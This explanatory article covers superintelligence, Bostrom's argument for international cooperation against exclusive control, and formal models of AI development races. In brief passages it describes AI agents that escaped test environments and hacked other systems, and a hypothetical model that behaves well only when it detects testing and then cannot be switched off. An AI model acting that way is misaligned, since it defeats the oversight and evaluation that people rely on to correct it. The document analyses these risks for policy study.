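# International coordination on superintelligence and the risk of exclusive control by a state or firm

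## Superintelligence, its builders and the dangers at issue

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Nobody has built one as of December 2026, but at least two organisations are named after the goal: Meta Superintelligence Labs, which is Meta's AI division, and Safe Superintelligence, a startup Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word its present meaning in *Superintelligence* (2014). He compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, which are stronger than humans but whose fate now depends more on humans than on themselves. He also argued that whoever first builds such a system might gain lasting control over everyone else, and that nations and organisations should therefore cooperate before anyone gets close. Governments, companies and researchers disagree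 about whether he was right and how to respond if he was.

### The basic terms

The most important phrase in the definition is "virtually all domains". Chess programs have been better than any human for years, but only at chess. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader mentioned a match in which the program Stockfish beat the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky by 3.5 to 0.5, even though he had help from an older chess program. A superintelligence would outperform the best physicists, generals and negotiators roughly as Stockfish outperformed Naroditsky.

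Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower threshold than superintelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. An AGI could do any desk job in a hospital, from billing to reading scans, about as well as the person who does it now.

The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is called the takeoff. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. In a fast takeoff, a laboratory that reached AGI in March might have a superintelligence by June, before a parliament had finished its first hearings. In a slow one, governments would have years to learn from intermediate systems. Bostrom instead calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries.

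Bostrom reasoned about the speed with a simple ratio, which the reading group's guide to his chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, gives as follows:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how much the system resists that effort. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely because, past a point called "crossover", the AI does most of the work of improving itself, so every gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. The guide uses an example to show how far an ordinary tool falls short of this. If Google makes its search 10% faster, and its staff spend half a percent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its work time, which will hardly speed up the next improvement. Only a product that did nearly all of Google's work would turn a 10%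 improvement into a gain of close to 10%.

The guide's author did not think Bostrom's argument succeeded. One gap is that even if AI research attracted far more money and talent when AI was around human level, a single project would not necessarily contribute as much to its own improvement as the rest of the world did. The writer Kevin Kelly also objects that faster thinking soon has to wait for slower processes.

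Compute means the chips and computing time used to train and run AI systems. Bostrom thought progress could be abrupt partly because a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. A developer with ten times the chips can run ten times as many copies of the same AI researcher at once.

The leading developer's lead is the time its closest rival would need to match its present capability. If the rival will need until June to match what the leader can do in January, the lead is five months. Five months is probably not much in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one it could be enough time to get from AGI to superintelligence.

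*Decisive strategic advantage* is Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. In the discussion under Grace's post, his readers argued over whether the American monopoly on the atomic bomb gave the United States such an advantage. One suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities in the first year and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another doubted this because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and losing a few cities might only have led Stalin to invade the rest of Europe. Grace added that even if the United States could have done it, a small group would have found it hard. With superintelligence, it is likewise unclear how large an advantage has to be before nobody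 can recover from it, and whether a firm could hold one or only a state could.

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) specifies that the agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic, a machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that had spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another. Bostrom meant the word to be neutral between good and bad cases, and he thought it more likely than not that a singleton would form eventually. A decisive strategic advantage is only an ability, and its holder may not use it to form a singleton. If the United States had such an advantage in 1946, it did not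 use it that way.

### Who builds the leading systems, and what they can do

As of December 2026, three US companies make the strongest publicly available models: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Meta, xAI and Microsoft offer competing products. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. These models trail the best American systems by some months. A photo illustration from Shenzhen that accompanies Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, shows a phone folder with nine AI apps, eight of them American, which is a fair picture of the market, though not a ranking.

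Developers now run these models as agents, which carry out multi-step computer tasks with little supervision. In a summary of a June 2026 executive order, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) described systems that can find previously unknown software vulnerabilities, write working exploits for them and conduct complex cyber operations with minimal human input. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed unwanted hacking by their agents, which got out of test environments and broke into other systems. Agents also do part of the work of AI research. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Anthropic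 redacted much of the evidence to avoid giving other developers a roadmap, and the computer scientist Ramez Naam complained that this made the conclusions too hard to verify. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for most of the increase, a very rough calculation suggests that AI now supplies between a quarter and a half of the total pace, plus whatever it contributed before, which is short of crossover but no longer far short. The forecasting group Sentinel changed its prediction after METR's report and now expects superhuman AI around 2028.

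### "Super intelligence" in American official texts

In US government documents from late 2026, "Super Intelligence" can refer to any artificial intelligence. On 29 September, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", as the law firm Wiley describes in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The new term takes the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people, and so includes spam filters. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term until they are amended. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc,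 2026).

In official texts, "super intelligence" usually means AI. The White House's *Lead the World in SI* page calls the administration's AI Action Plan the "SI Action Plan". In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the White House said that both sides had accepted the term (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue's name is not evidence that the two governments have begun to negotiate over superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

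Usage is not settled even in Washington. Giella found both terms on the State Department's page about Pax Silica, an initiative on the AI supply chain. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "SI" for models at or near what he called the high bar of super intelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders uses the older sense when he calls for a ban on superintelligence. Under the definition in Trump's order, his ban would also cover spam filters. Spelling helps a little to distinguish the two senses, since the technology industry mostly writes "superintelligence" and the White House writes "Super Intelligence".

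### Four dangers

People who call superintelligence dangerous may be worried about an accident, exclusive use, rogue use, or a war to stop a rival. Cooperation between governments would help with some of these much more than with others.

Haste could cause an accident even if nobody intends harm. Suppose a laboratory finds that its newest model behaves well when it can tell that it is being tested, and badly when it cannot. The engineers ask for four months to find out why. A rival is six weeks behind, so the managers correct the bad behaviour they can see without finding its cause, and set the model to designing its successor. By the time anyone understands the successor's goals, nobody can switch it off. Writers on the subject call this pressure a race dynamic, in which each developer cuts back on safety for fear that a rival will finish first. An agreement between governments could relieve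 much of the pressure, because a developer loses much less by pausing if its rival has to pause too. The extra time would help only if researchers used it to work out how to align a superintelligence, which means getting it to pursue what its makers intend. Evan Hubinger, who heads Anthropic's work on alignment, said in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan" for doing this.

If the engineering succeeds, the remaining danger is exclusive use, in which one state, firm or group has a superintelligence that does exactly what it is told, uses it for its own ends, and shuts everyone else out of control and benefit. A government could use its system to infiltrate the command networks of every other army and then redraw borders. A company's system could beat every competitor in one industry after another until no legislature dared to tax the owner. Bostrom described this danger in 2005,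 writing of a single state, elite group or individual who gains a decisive technological advantage and uses it against the rest of humanity. He also explained why a bad singleton would be worse than a bad state. Rivals can overtake or invade a badly run country, its people can emigrate, and reformers can point to somewhere better. A singleton has no neighbours, so these remedies would be missing, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever.

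Governments could protect one another against exclusive use of superintelligence by sharing control of it, or by agreeing in advance how to divide the gains. A treaty does less to restrain a firm on a government's own soil or a president who uses the system against his own citizens, which are mostly matters for domestic law. A pact between the United States and China that only replaced one owner with two also wouldn't seem like much of a solution to countries such as Kenya or Indonesia.

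Rogue use is use by someone acting outside any lawful or agreed authority, whereas an exclusive owner may be acting legally. A colonel with valid credentials might use the army's system to plan a coup, a thief might use a stolen copy of the model, or a government might sign a treaty and keep running an undeclared data centre. Common security standards would make theft harder, and verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, is aimed at undeclared data centres. Preventing the colonel's coup is up to his own government. Cooperation also makes possible one form of rogue use, called breakout, in which a party secretly or openly departs from an agreement to gain a lead.

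War or sabotage could break out before anyone has built superintelligence. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the coming of AGI, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in the chapter *the free world must prevail* that those who have superintelligence will completely dominate those who do not. If the leaders of a nuclear-armed state believed this, and their spies told them a rival would get there by spring, they might decide that winter was their last chance to act and cut the power to the rival's data centres. If the rival then switched to backup generators, they might launch missiles. All of this could happen even if the spies were wrong. Cooperation between governments addresses this danger more directly than the others, because it comes from their fear of each other. Inspections could correct a false belief, and a hotline could give leaders a few more hours. The United States and China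 agreed on a channel for AI incidents at their September summit, though Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would count.

Reducing one of these dangers can increase another. If governments put all the work into a single guarded project, they would end the race and make theft harder, but whoever ran the project could keep the technology for their own use. If developers published every model, no one could monopolise the technology, but people who wanted to misuse it would not need credentials to get access. A threat to destroy any data centre that takes the lead might prevent domination, but it would create a standing risk of war. Much of the disagreement over policy arises because writers differ on which danger they fear most.

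### Four positions

The main proposals fall into four groups.

- One side, usually the United States with its allies, should get there first and stay ahead, as Aschenbrenner argues for superintelligence and as the US government's *AI Action Plan* has it for AI in general.
- Rivals should deter one another, each standing ready to sabotage any project that threatens to pull ahead.
- Governments should stop the development of superintelligence by international agreement.
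- States should build superintelligence together, or own it together, so that none of them can use it alone.

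## Bostrom's argument that nations and organisations should cooperate

Bostrom gives only a few pages of *Superintelligence* to cooperation, but they depend on earlier chapters about how fast AI might improve and what its first owner could do with it. He spreads the reasoning over chapters 5, 11 and 14 and never lists its steps. Put in order, they are roughly these:

1. If the takeoff is fast, the leading project will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.
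2. A superintelligence with that advantage, or the people who control it, would face fewer obstacles to using it than past leaders did.
3. Rivals who foresee this will race to be first.
4. Racing makes them spend less on safety and may lead them to attack one another.
5. Cooperation removes much of the motive for racing, because nobody loses everything by coming second.

Bostrom concludes that nations and organisations should cooperate, starting before any of them gets close to superintelligence. A race could begin even if a decisive advantage is impossible, since governments act on what they believe. But the winner of such a race could not dominate anyone, so the main reasons left for cooperating would be to prevent accidents and wars.

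### How a short lead could become decisive

Bostrom compared the likely length of a takeoff with the length of past technological leads to judge whether one project would get far ahead of the rest. He looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both thought strategically important. The second superpower was 49 months behind with the atomic bomb and 60 months behind with missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads, but only one month behind in putting a human into space. A two-week takeoff would be shorter than all six gaps, so the leader would finish before its rival had started. A takeoff of several decades would be longer than any of them, so several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

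In a takeoff of medium length, the leader can still win outright if progress speeds up partway through. Bostrom imagined a one-year takeoff in which the leader is six months ahead. If the AI needs nine months to reach crossover and only three more to become a superintelligence, the leader finishes three months before its rival reaches crossover.

He also gave a version with equations. Let I be the system's capability and c the effort that people put into improving it, which stays constant. Suppose too that recalcitrance falls as the system improves, so that a system twice as capable is half as hard to improve. Then:

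Before crossover: dI/dt = cI

After crossover: dI/dt = (c + I)I

The extra I in the second line represents the system's work on itself. If capability doubled every 18 months before crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months of crossover. At that point, a rival six months behind on the same curve would have less than four times the capability it had at its own crossover. Bostrom offered the curve only as an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that improvement keeps getting easier. If recalcitrance stayed constant and the AI did all the work, growth would be exponential, and the leader would stay ahead by the same ratio.

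Rivals might also catch up by copying. Bostrom accepted that imitation usually helps whoever is behind, but he thought a rival that fell too far back could stop benefiting from it. The rival may not understand the leader's newest methods well enough to use them, and it can't learn an AI's methods by hiring away unhappy employees. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed in the discussion under Katja Grace's post that very fast change could give a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times as productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought someone was more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to get away with stealing everyone else's.

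### Why the winner might use its lead

Human leaders have had several reasons to hold back from conquest. Bostrom examined which of them would still apply with superintelligence. States rarely gamble all their territory on a one-in-ten chance of growing tenfold. Revolutions often turn out differently from what their leaders promised, so people hesitate before taking an irreversible step. Conspirators have to fear one another: if sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power from the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty may then do the same to the other twenty-five. Conquest is also expensive and deadly. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a nuclear first strike while only the United States had nuclear weapons, but fighting such a war would have killed an almost unthinkable number of people.

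A superintelligence acting for itself might escape all of these restraints. It might want a second galaxy as much as the first, it would probably foresee the results of a takeover better than any general could, and it would have no fellow conspirators. Bostrom worked out the argument mainly for this case. People who control an obedient superintelligence would keep some human restraints, since they might still dislike gambles and distrust each other, but they would have to sacrifice far less to conquer others. Bostrom imagined a country that could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone, or persuade their populations to disarm through a brilliant propaganda campaign. If the aim was a fair and representative world government, he was not sure that anyone would have a cogent moral objection. One fairly obvious objection is that the people being disarmed could not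 check the aim until it was too late to resist.

Whoever controlled a superintelligence would also need fewer people to help them hold power. A dictator today depends on soldiers and police, who may refuse an order. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, pointed out that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of the public or the wider elite.

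### What cooperation would change

Fear of being overtaken is enough to start a race. The Allies hurried to build the atomic bomb partly because they wrongly believed that Germany might be close to one. Bostrom expected at least a mild race towards superintelligence and possibly a severe one, and he illustrated the danger with a simple formal model of competing teams. He also expected states to interfere with each other directly. A government that saw a foreign project nearing takeoff might try to get hold of it through espionage, bribery or conquest, and might destroy it if that failed.

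Bostrom thought rivals would take fewer risks if each had a stake in the others' success. A team that expects to lose everything by coming second will accept almost any danger to come first, but one that expects a decent share either way has much less to lose from an extra month of testing. *Superintelligence 28*, the reading group's guide to this part of the book, lists the benefits he expected from cooperation. Developers would put more work into safety and share what they learned. For example, a laboratory that found a way to catch a deceptive model would tell its rivals. Developers would also do less damage to each other, and more people would share in the gains. AI would arrive more slowly, which would give governments more time to think.

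Slower progress does not benefit everyone. Bostrom noted that people who care mainly about those now living have a reason to hurry, because almost everyone now alive will be dead within a century unless something like superintelligence extends their lives. A seventy-year-old, for example, might reasonably want the race to continue.

Rivals may lose less by sharing the gains than it seems, because most people benefit less from each additional dollar. Suppose that a state gains one unit of satisfaction from every tenfold increase in its wealth, and that the winner of a race will end up 100 times as rich as the loser. Winning is then worth two units more than losing. An agreed half share would leave the state 50 times as rich as a loser, which is worth 1.7 units more than losing. The state should therefore race only if it puts its chance of winning above 85%, and two rivals cannot both be right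 about that. The risk of an accident would raise that threshold.

Bostrom and colleagues made a similar point about power, that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own lives than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Vast growth would also make generosity cheap. They calculated that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold (about six doublings), 5% of it could pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. In an extreme case, a winner could give everyone a good life with 0.1% of its output, so whether it gave anything at all would matter much more than whether it gave 0.1% or 10%.

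Bostrom saw a weakness in this argument. A billionaire today has no time to enjoy a second billion, but if money could buy more years of life, the second billion might be worth nearly as much as the first. The argument also does little to persuade leaders who care about rank, since a half share leaves them level with the rival they wanted to beat.

Agreement should be easiest before anyone knows who will develop superintelligence first, just as neighbours will more readily insure each other against fire before they know whose house will burn. Bostrom and colleagues call this a veil of ignorance, John Rawls's term for choosing rules without knowing one's own place in society. But at such an early stage, few governments think the matter important enough to negotiate over. By December 2026 more of them do, but agreement has also become harder because everyone can see which few companies are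 ahead.

### The common good principle

Bostrom suggested starting with a principle that people could endorse long before they were ready for a treaty. Under his common good principle, as given in *Superintelligence 28*, developers should build superintelligence solely to benefit humanity as a whole, and should be guided by "widely shared ethical ideals". The principle does not specify who decides which ideals are widely shared.

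A firm could accept the principle and still make money by adopting a windfall clause, a promise to give humanity any profits above some very high ceiling. If a firm set the ceiling at $1 trillion a year and earned $3 trillion, it would owe $2 trillion, or about $250 a person. Making the promise in advance costs firms little, because hardly any of them expect to reach the ceiling. O'Keefe and colleagues later developed the idea in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). The clause covers only money, so a firm could pay everything it had promised and still have sole control of the system.

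In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Miles Brundage (2015) called the principle worthy but doubted that it was much of an advance, since people had long recognised how much research matters to society and called for building values into technology. He also complained that Bostrom did not explain how to get competing AI companies to invest in each other.

### Bostrom's own doubts

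A joint project would be much more ambitious than a principle. Bostrom thought it could work even if states could not monitor every laboratory, because a well-funded coalition would have a good chance of beating rivals that had to stay small to avoid detection. He gave the International Space Station, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider as precedents, but conceded that the partners in those projects mainly wanted to share costs. States are more suspicious of each other when their security is at stake. In 1986 President Reagan offered to share missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union, but Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him because the Americans would not even share milking machines. Members of a joint AI project might also suspect one another of using its ideas to speed up a secret national project.

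For this reason the project might need almost infeasible security, up to nearly complete isolation from the outside world. Isolation would make it hard for the governments that are supposed to share control to check what the researchers were doing. A software developer in the reading group, who thought that small teams in one office write the best software, proposed that a single core team should write the code while outside teams study it for flaws. The outside teams would make it harder for the core team to cheat, but each additional person with access could also leak the code.

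Bostrom also questioned whether cooperation before a takeoff would lead to cooperation after it. If a takeoff normally leaves one project in charge, then even a race without cooperation could end in a singleton, and so in a world that is able to coordinate. Cooperation that keeps several projects level might instead leave several powers with superintelligences and nobody able to settle their disputes. Bostrom did not think such a world would be safe or pleasant. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he described how employers would keep copying digital workers until another copy earned no more than its electricity and hardware cost, and how a country that passed laws to protect these workers would lose business to countries that did not. He wanted a world that could solve its common problems, and a good singleton would be one way to get it, so he was not simply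 trying to stop anyone from winning.

### How the idea developed from 2005 to 2019

Bostrom had already suggested in *What is a Singleton?* that the gains from superintelligence could be divided more fairly if a singleton existed before anyone obtained it. If a state or a small group obtains superintelligence first and then forms a singleton, it can keep the gains for itself. Bostrom offered no plan for creating a singleton beforehand, but he thought a catastrophe might build support for one, as the two world wars had for the League of Nations and the United Nations.

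In the 2017 paper, Bostrom distinguished cooperation from giving technology away. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to empower as many people as possible to have AI. Bostrom agreed that publishing code and methods would make it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits, but argued that it would also reduce the leading developers' head start. A developer that needs six months to build and test its controls after the rest of the AI is working can do so if it has a year's lead. If ten others have the same code, at least one will probably go ahead without the controls. Bostrom therefore favoured openness about safety methods, goals and plans, but was much more wary of openness about code and scientific methods, at least in the final stages of development.

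A year's lead is hard to judge because it gives the leader time to be careful but could also let it shut everyone else out. To address this, Bostrom proposed giving competitors something to gain from the leader's success, through measures such as joint research ventures and holding stock in each other's companies.

In the 2018 paper, Bostrom and colleagues extended the argument to people who are not in the race. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still bear her share of the risk from superintelligence, so fairness requires that she also receive a share of the benefits. On this view, countries without a leading laboratory are asking for compensation rather than charity. Bostrom and colleagues also made a proposal that fits less well with the case for cooperation. If a failure of coordination threatened catastrophe, someone would have to be able to stabilise the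 world in time. As a last resort, this might mean preferring a path that gives one actor a decisive strategic advantage, even though the prospect of such an advantage is what makes rivals race.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One example is a weapon that makes it safe to strike first. Two rival states might then each attack out of fear that the other was about to, even though both would prefer peace. Bostrom named AI among the possible sources of such a weapon. A global authority could solve the problem by forbidding every state to use it, though he warned that a bad ideology might capture that authority permanently.

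The paper's main addition to the case for cooperation is an argument against waiting. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. States need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, negotiate it and set up the institutions, and one country may change its mind while another is being persuaded. The danger might not become obvious until shortly before the measures are needed, or even afterwards. Bostrom acknowledged that, for the purposes of this argument, a single dominant superpower able to impose order in an emergency would be as effective as an agreement. He did not claim that this would be desirable overall, and in 2025 he proposed a different approach: spreading ownership of AI developers among investors around the world.

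### Objections from Miles Brundage

Brundage's most important objection, in comments printed in *Superintelligence 28*, was that many of Bostrom's proposals depend on low recalcitrance, meaning that AI is easy to improve. A secretive international project makes sense if a breakthrough could come suddenly, but much less sense if progress is slow and incremental. In his review, Brundage added that Bostrom had not settled the question. The economist Robin Hanson thinks of intelligence as a large collection of separate mental skills, with no single place where a project could improve them all. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that growing complexity might stall research at around the human level.

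The evidence from 2026 is worse for Bengio's suggestion than for Hanson's. The speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic does not look like progress hitting a wall, but several companies are still close together at the front, roughly as Hanson would expect. If the takeoff turns out to be slow, the case for a secret joint project becomes much weaker. The case for a treaty may become stronger, because governments would have years to negotiate it.

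Brundage also questioned whether developers have to choose between safety and speed. Many researchers care about safety, customers may prefer companies that behave well, and an AI that works alongside people for long periods may have to be safe to be useful. A hospital, for example, will not keep paying for a system that invents test results. One member of the reading group replied that Bostrom was right to focus on cases where such incentives fail, since those are the cases where policy makes a difference. This seems right about superintelligence, because customers reward safety they can see, and a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested might still sell well.

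### Whether a promise would bind the winner

Another member of the group accepted the common good principle but doubted that it would matter. The member wrote that everyone would support it beforehand, but a party that gained the lead would be unlikely to share with its competitors or enemies. In the member's view, the only hope was to entangle the parties so thoroughly and so early that none could seize control by cheating.

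AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, reached a similar conclusion using the economist Scott Barrett's classification of global public goods. Some of these goods require only one country to act. For example, any government able to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth would have every reason to do so. Preventing one group from capturing the benefits of superintelligence is harder, because every country that could capture them has to refrain. Treaties and norms can sometimes produce restraint, and the group pointed out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even when it would have gained a military advantage.

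The comparison with the nuclear taboo only partly supports Bostrom's argument. A state that breaks the taboo risks its reputation and perhaps a nuclear war, whereas the holder of a decisive strategic advantage would have little to fear from anyone. Before anyone gained that advantage, a principle could still build trust and make rivals less desperate to win. But to restrain the eventual winner, the parties would need an arrangement that the winner could not undo alone. Bostrom himself argued that a policy of openness is not a credible commitment to share if the developer can reverse it. A company would find it harder to break its word if its rivals already owned a third of its stock, at least while the courts could still enforce those shareholders' rights.

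## Why rivals race even when racing endangers them all

Bostrom's case for cooperation assumes that developers will race even when they know that racing makes a disaster more likely. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model to find out when that would happen. The teams in the model fully understand the danger, but each is only as careful as its own interests justify. With five teams, that can still leave a 70% chance of disaster.

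### A model of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

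For example, a team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.8 scores 0.4. It loses to a weaker team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.6. The weaker team wins by being careless, and its AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

The maximum, µ, determines how much a team can gain by cutting corners. If µ is 10, most teams are too far apart for a little carelessness to change their order. If µ is 0.1, the result depends almost entirely on which team takes the fewest precautions.

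A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

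- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and letting a rival win is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se. The expected gain is therefore εse/µ.
- With probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and its AI is now less likely to work by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

Every team keeps cutting while the gain exceeds the loss, and stops when they are equal:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

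If µ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). For example, if there are two teams (n = 2), with e = 1 and µ = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the risk is 25%.

Both teams would prefer complete safety, because each would still win half the time and its expected payoff would rise from 0.375 to 0.5. But if both started at complete safety, a team that cut its safety by a small amount ε would raise its payoff by 0.67ε through better odds of winning and lower it by only 0.5ε through a higher risk of disaster. Both teams would therefore keep cutting until they were back at 0.75. That level is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

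### When teams know how capable they are

Suppose next that each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. It wins if all n − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Weighing a small cut in the same way gives the condition e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is a straight line:

s = x/(en − e + 1)

With two teams and e = 1, each team's safety level is half its capability. The stronger team always wins, and its capability averages 1 when µ = 1.5. The winner's safety level therefore averages 0.5, and the risk is 50%. In general, when µ is at most en − e + 1, the risk is 1 − (µ × n)/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)].

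Weak teams now know that they are weak, so they take less care. This brings everyone's scores closer together, so a team that cuts care further overtakes more rivals, and strong teams have to take less care as well. Even the strongest possible team, with a capability of 1.5, takes only as much care as every team did when nobody knew anything about capabilities.

If all capabilities are public, the leader's choice of safety level depends on Δ, the gap between the top two teams. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up would have to lower its own to s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. Its expected payoff from staying behind is (1 − e)s. It will therefore stay behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses exactly that level, or complete safety if the gap is large enough. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3. Averaging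 over all possible gaps gives a risk of 52% for two teams.

The table gives the risk of disaster in each case, with µ = 1.5 throughout.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

### Merging teams, reducing hostility and sharing information

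Merging five teams into two lowers the risk in every column, but by much more when the teams don't know their capabilities (from 70% to 25%) than when they do (from 75% to about 50%). If all five merged into one, it would have no rival to beat and so no reason to skimp on safety. This is a strong argument for a joint project to prevent accidents, though the model doesn't cover what the single team would do with its AI.

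Mergers can also increase the risk. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the formulas give a risk of about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

Reducing hostility (e) is more dependable because it lowers the risk whatever the teams know. Halving it cuts the risk from 25% to zero when the teams know nothing, and from about 50% to about 30% otherwise. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. A promise to share the gains would also reduce hostility.

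The result for information surprised Armstrong and colleagues because it seems to count against openness. Two hostile teams run twice the risk once they learn their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to the ignorant case, since nobody knew how hard AI would be. That is no longer true, as developers in 2026 can compare their models on public benchmarks within days of a release, so they are probably closer to the right-hand column. Moving there from the middle column changes the risk very little, and slightly reduces it when teams are less hostile.

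The warning also applies only to knowledge of who is ahead. The model leaves out the sharing of safety methods, which Bostrom favoured. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, found Bostrom's argument incomplete because competing teams hide their capability methods from each other as well as their safety methods. A race with less sharing might be slower as well as less safe, and Tomasik could not tell which effect would be larger.

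### What later models change

Armstrong and colleagues said the policy lessons in the 2016 journal version of their paper depend on whether the results hold in more realistic models. In their model, teams choose once and never see how their rivals respond. Safety only slows them down, though in reality a safer product might sell better. The teams differ only in their randomly assigned capability, and they can't bargain, make threats or sign contracts.

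Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (2019), proposed a model in which teams repeatedly choose between a slow, safe option and a fast, unsafe one. Teams could then reward each other or punish a careless rival, for example by refusing to share research with it or by damaging its reputation so that it struggles to hire. An institution could also reward or punish teams by granting or withholding access to a common pool of data and tools. Research on other cooperation problems suggests that the institution should start by rewarding compliance and switch to punishing violations once most of the group complies.

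Repeated interaction can make restraint possible without any institution. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge. Suppose that both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced, and by 5% if they kept pace with safety knowledge. Both firms would then do better by keeping pace whenever racing carries a constant risk of disaster above 5% a year.

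Rival firms won't necessarily pace themselves, because each also wants to get ahead of the other. Fudenberg and Koh found that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects its rival to do. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier, but firms may still race even if safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities.

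Openness looks better in this model than in the 2013 one. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the 2013 model, which is a one-shot game, a team that learns about its rivals can use the knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up. In this repeated game, it can also see that they are holding back and do the same.

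Other models relax different assumptions. As Fudenberg and Koh describe them, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied races in which developers can learn more by waiting, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied how uncertainty about unequal capabilities affects spending on safety. Learning gives even a selfish developer a reason to wait, which the teams in the 2013 model lacked. Uncertainty could be dangerous if it leads a developer that is too far behind to win to believe it is nearly level, and so to take risks that gain it nothing.

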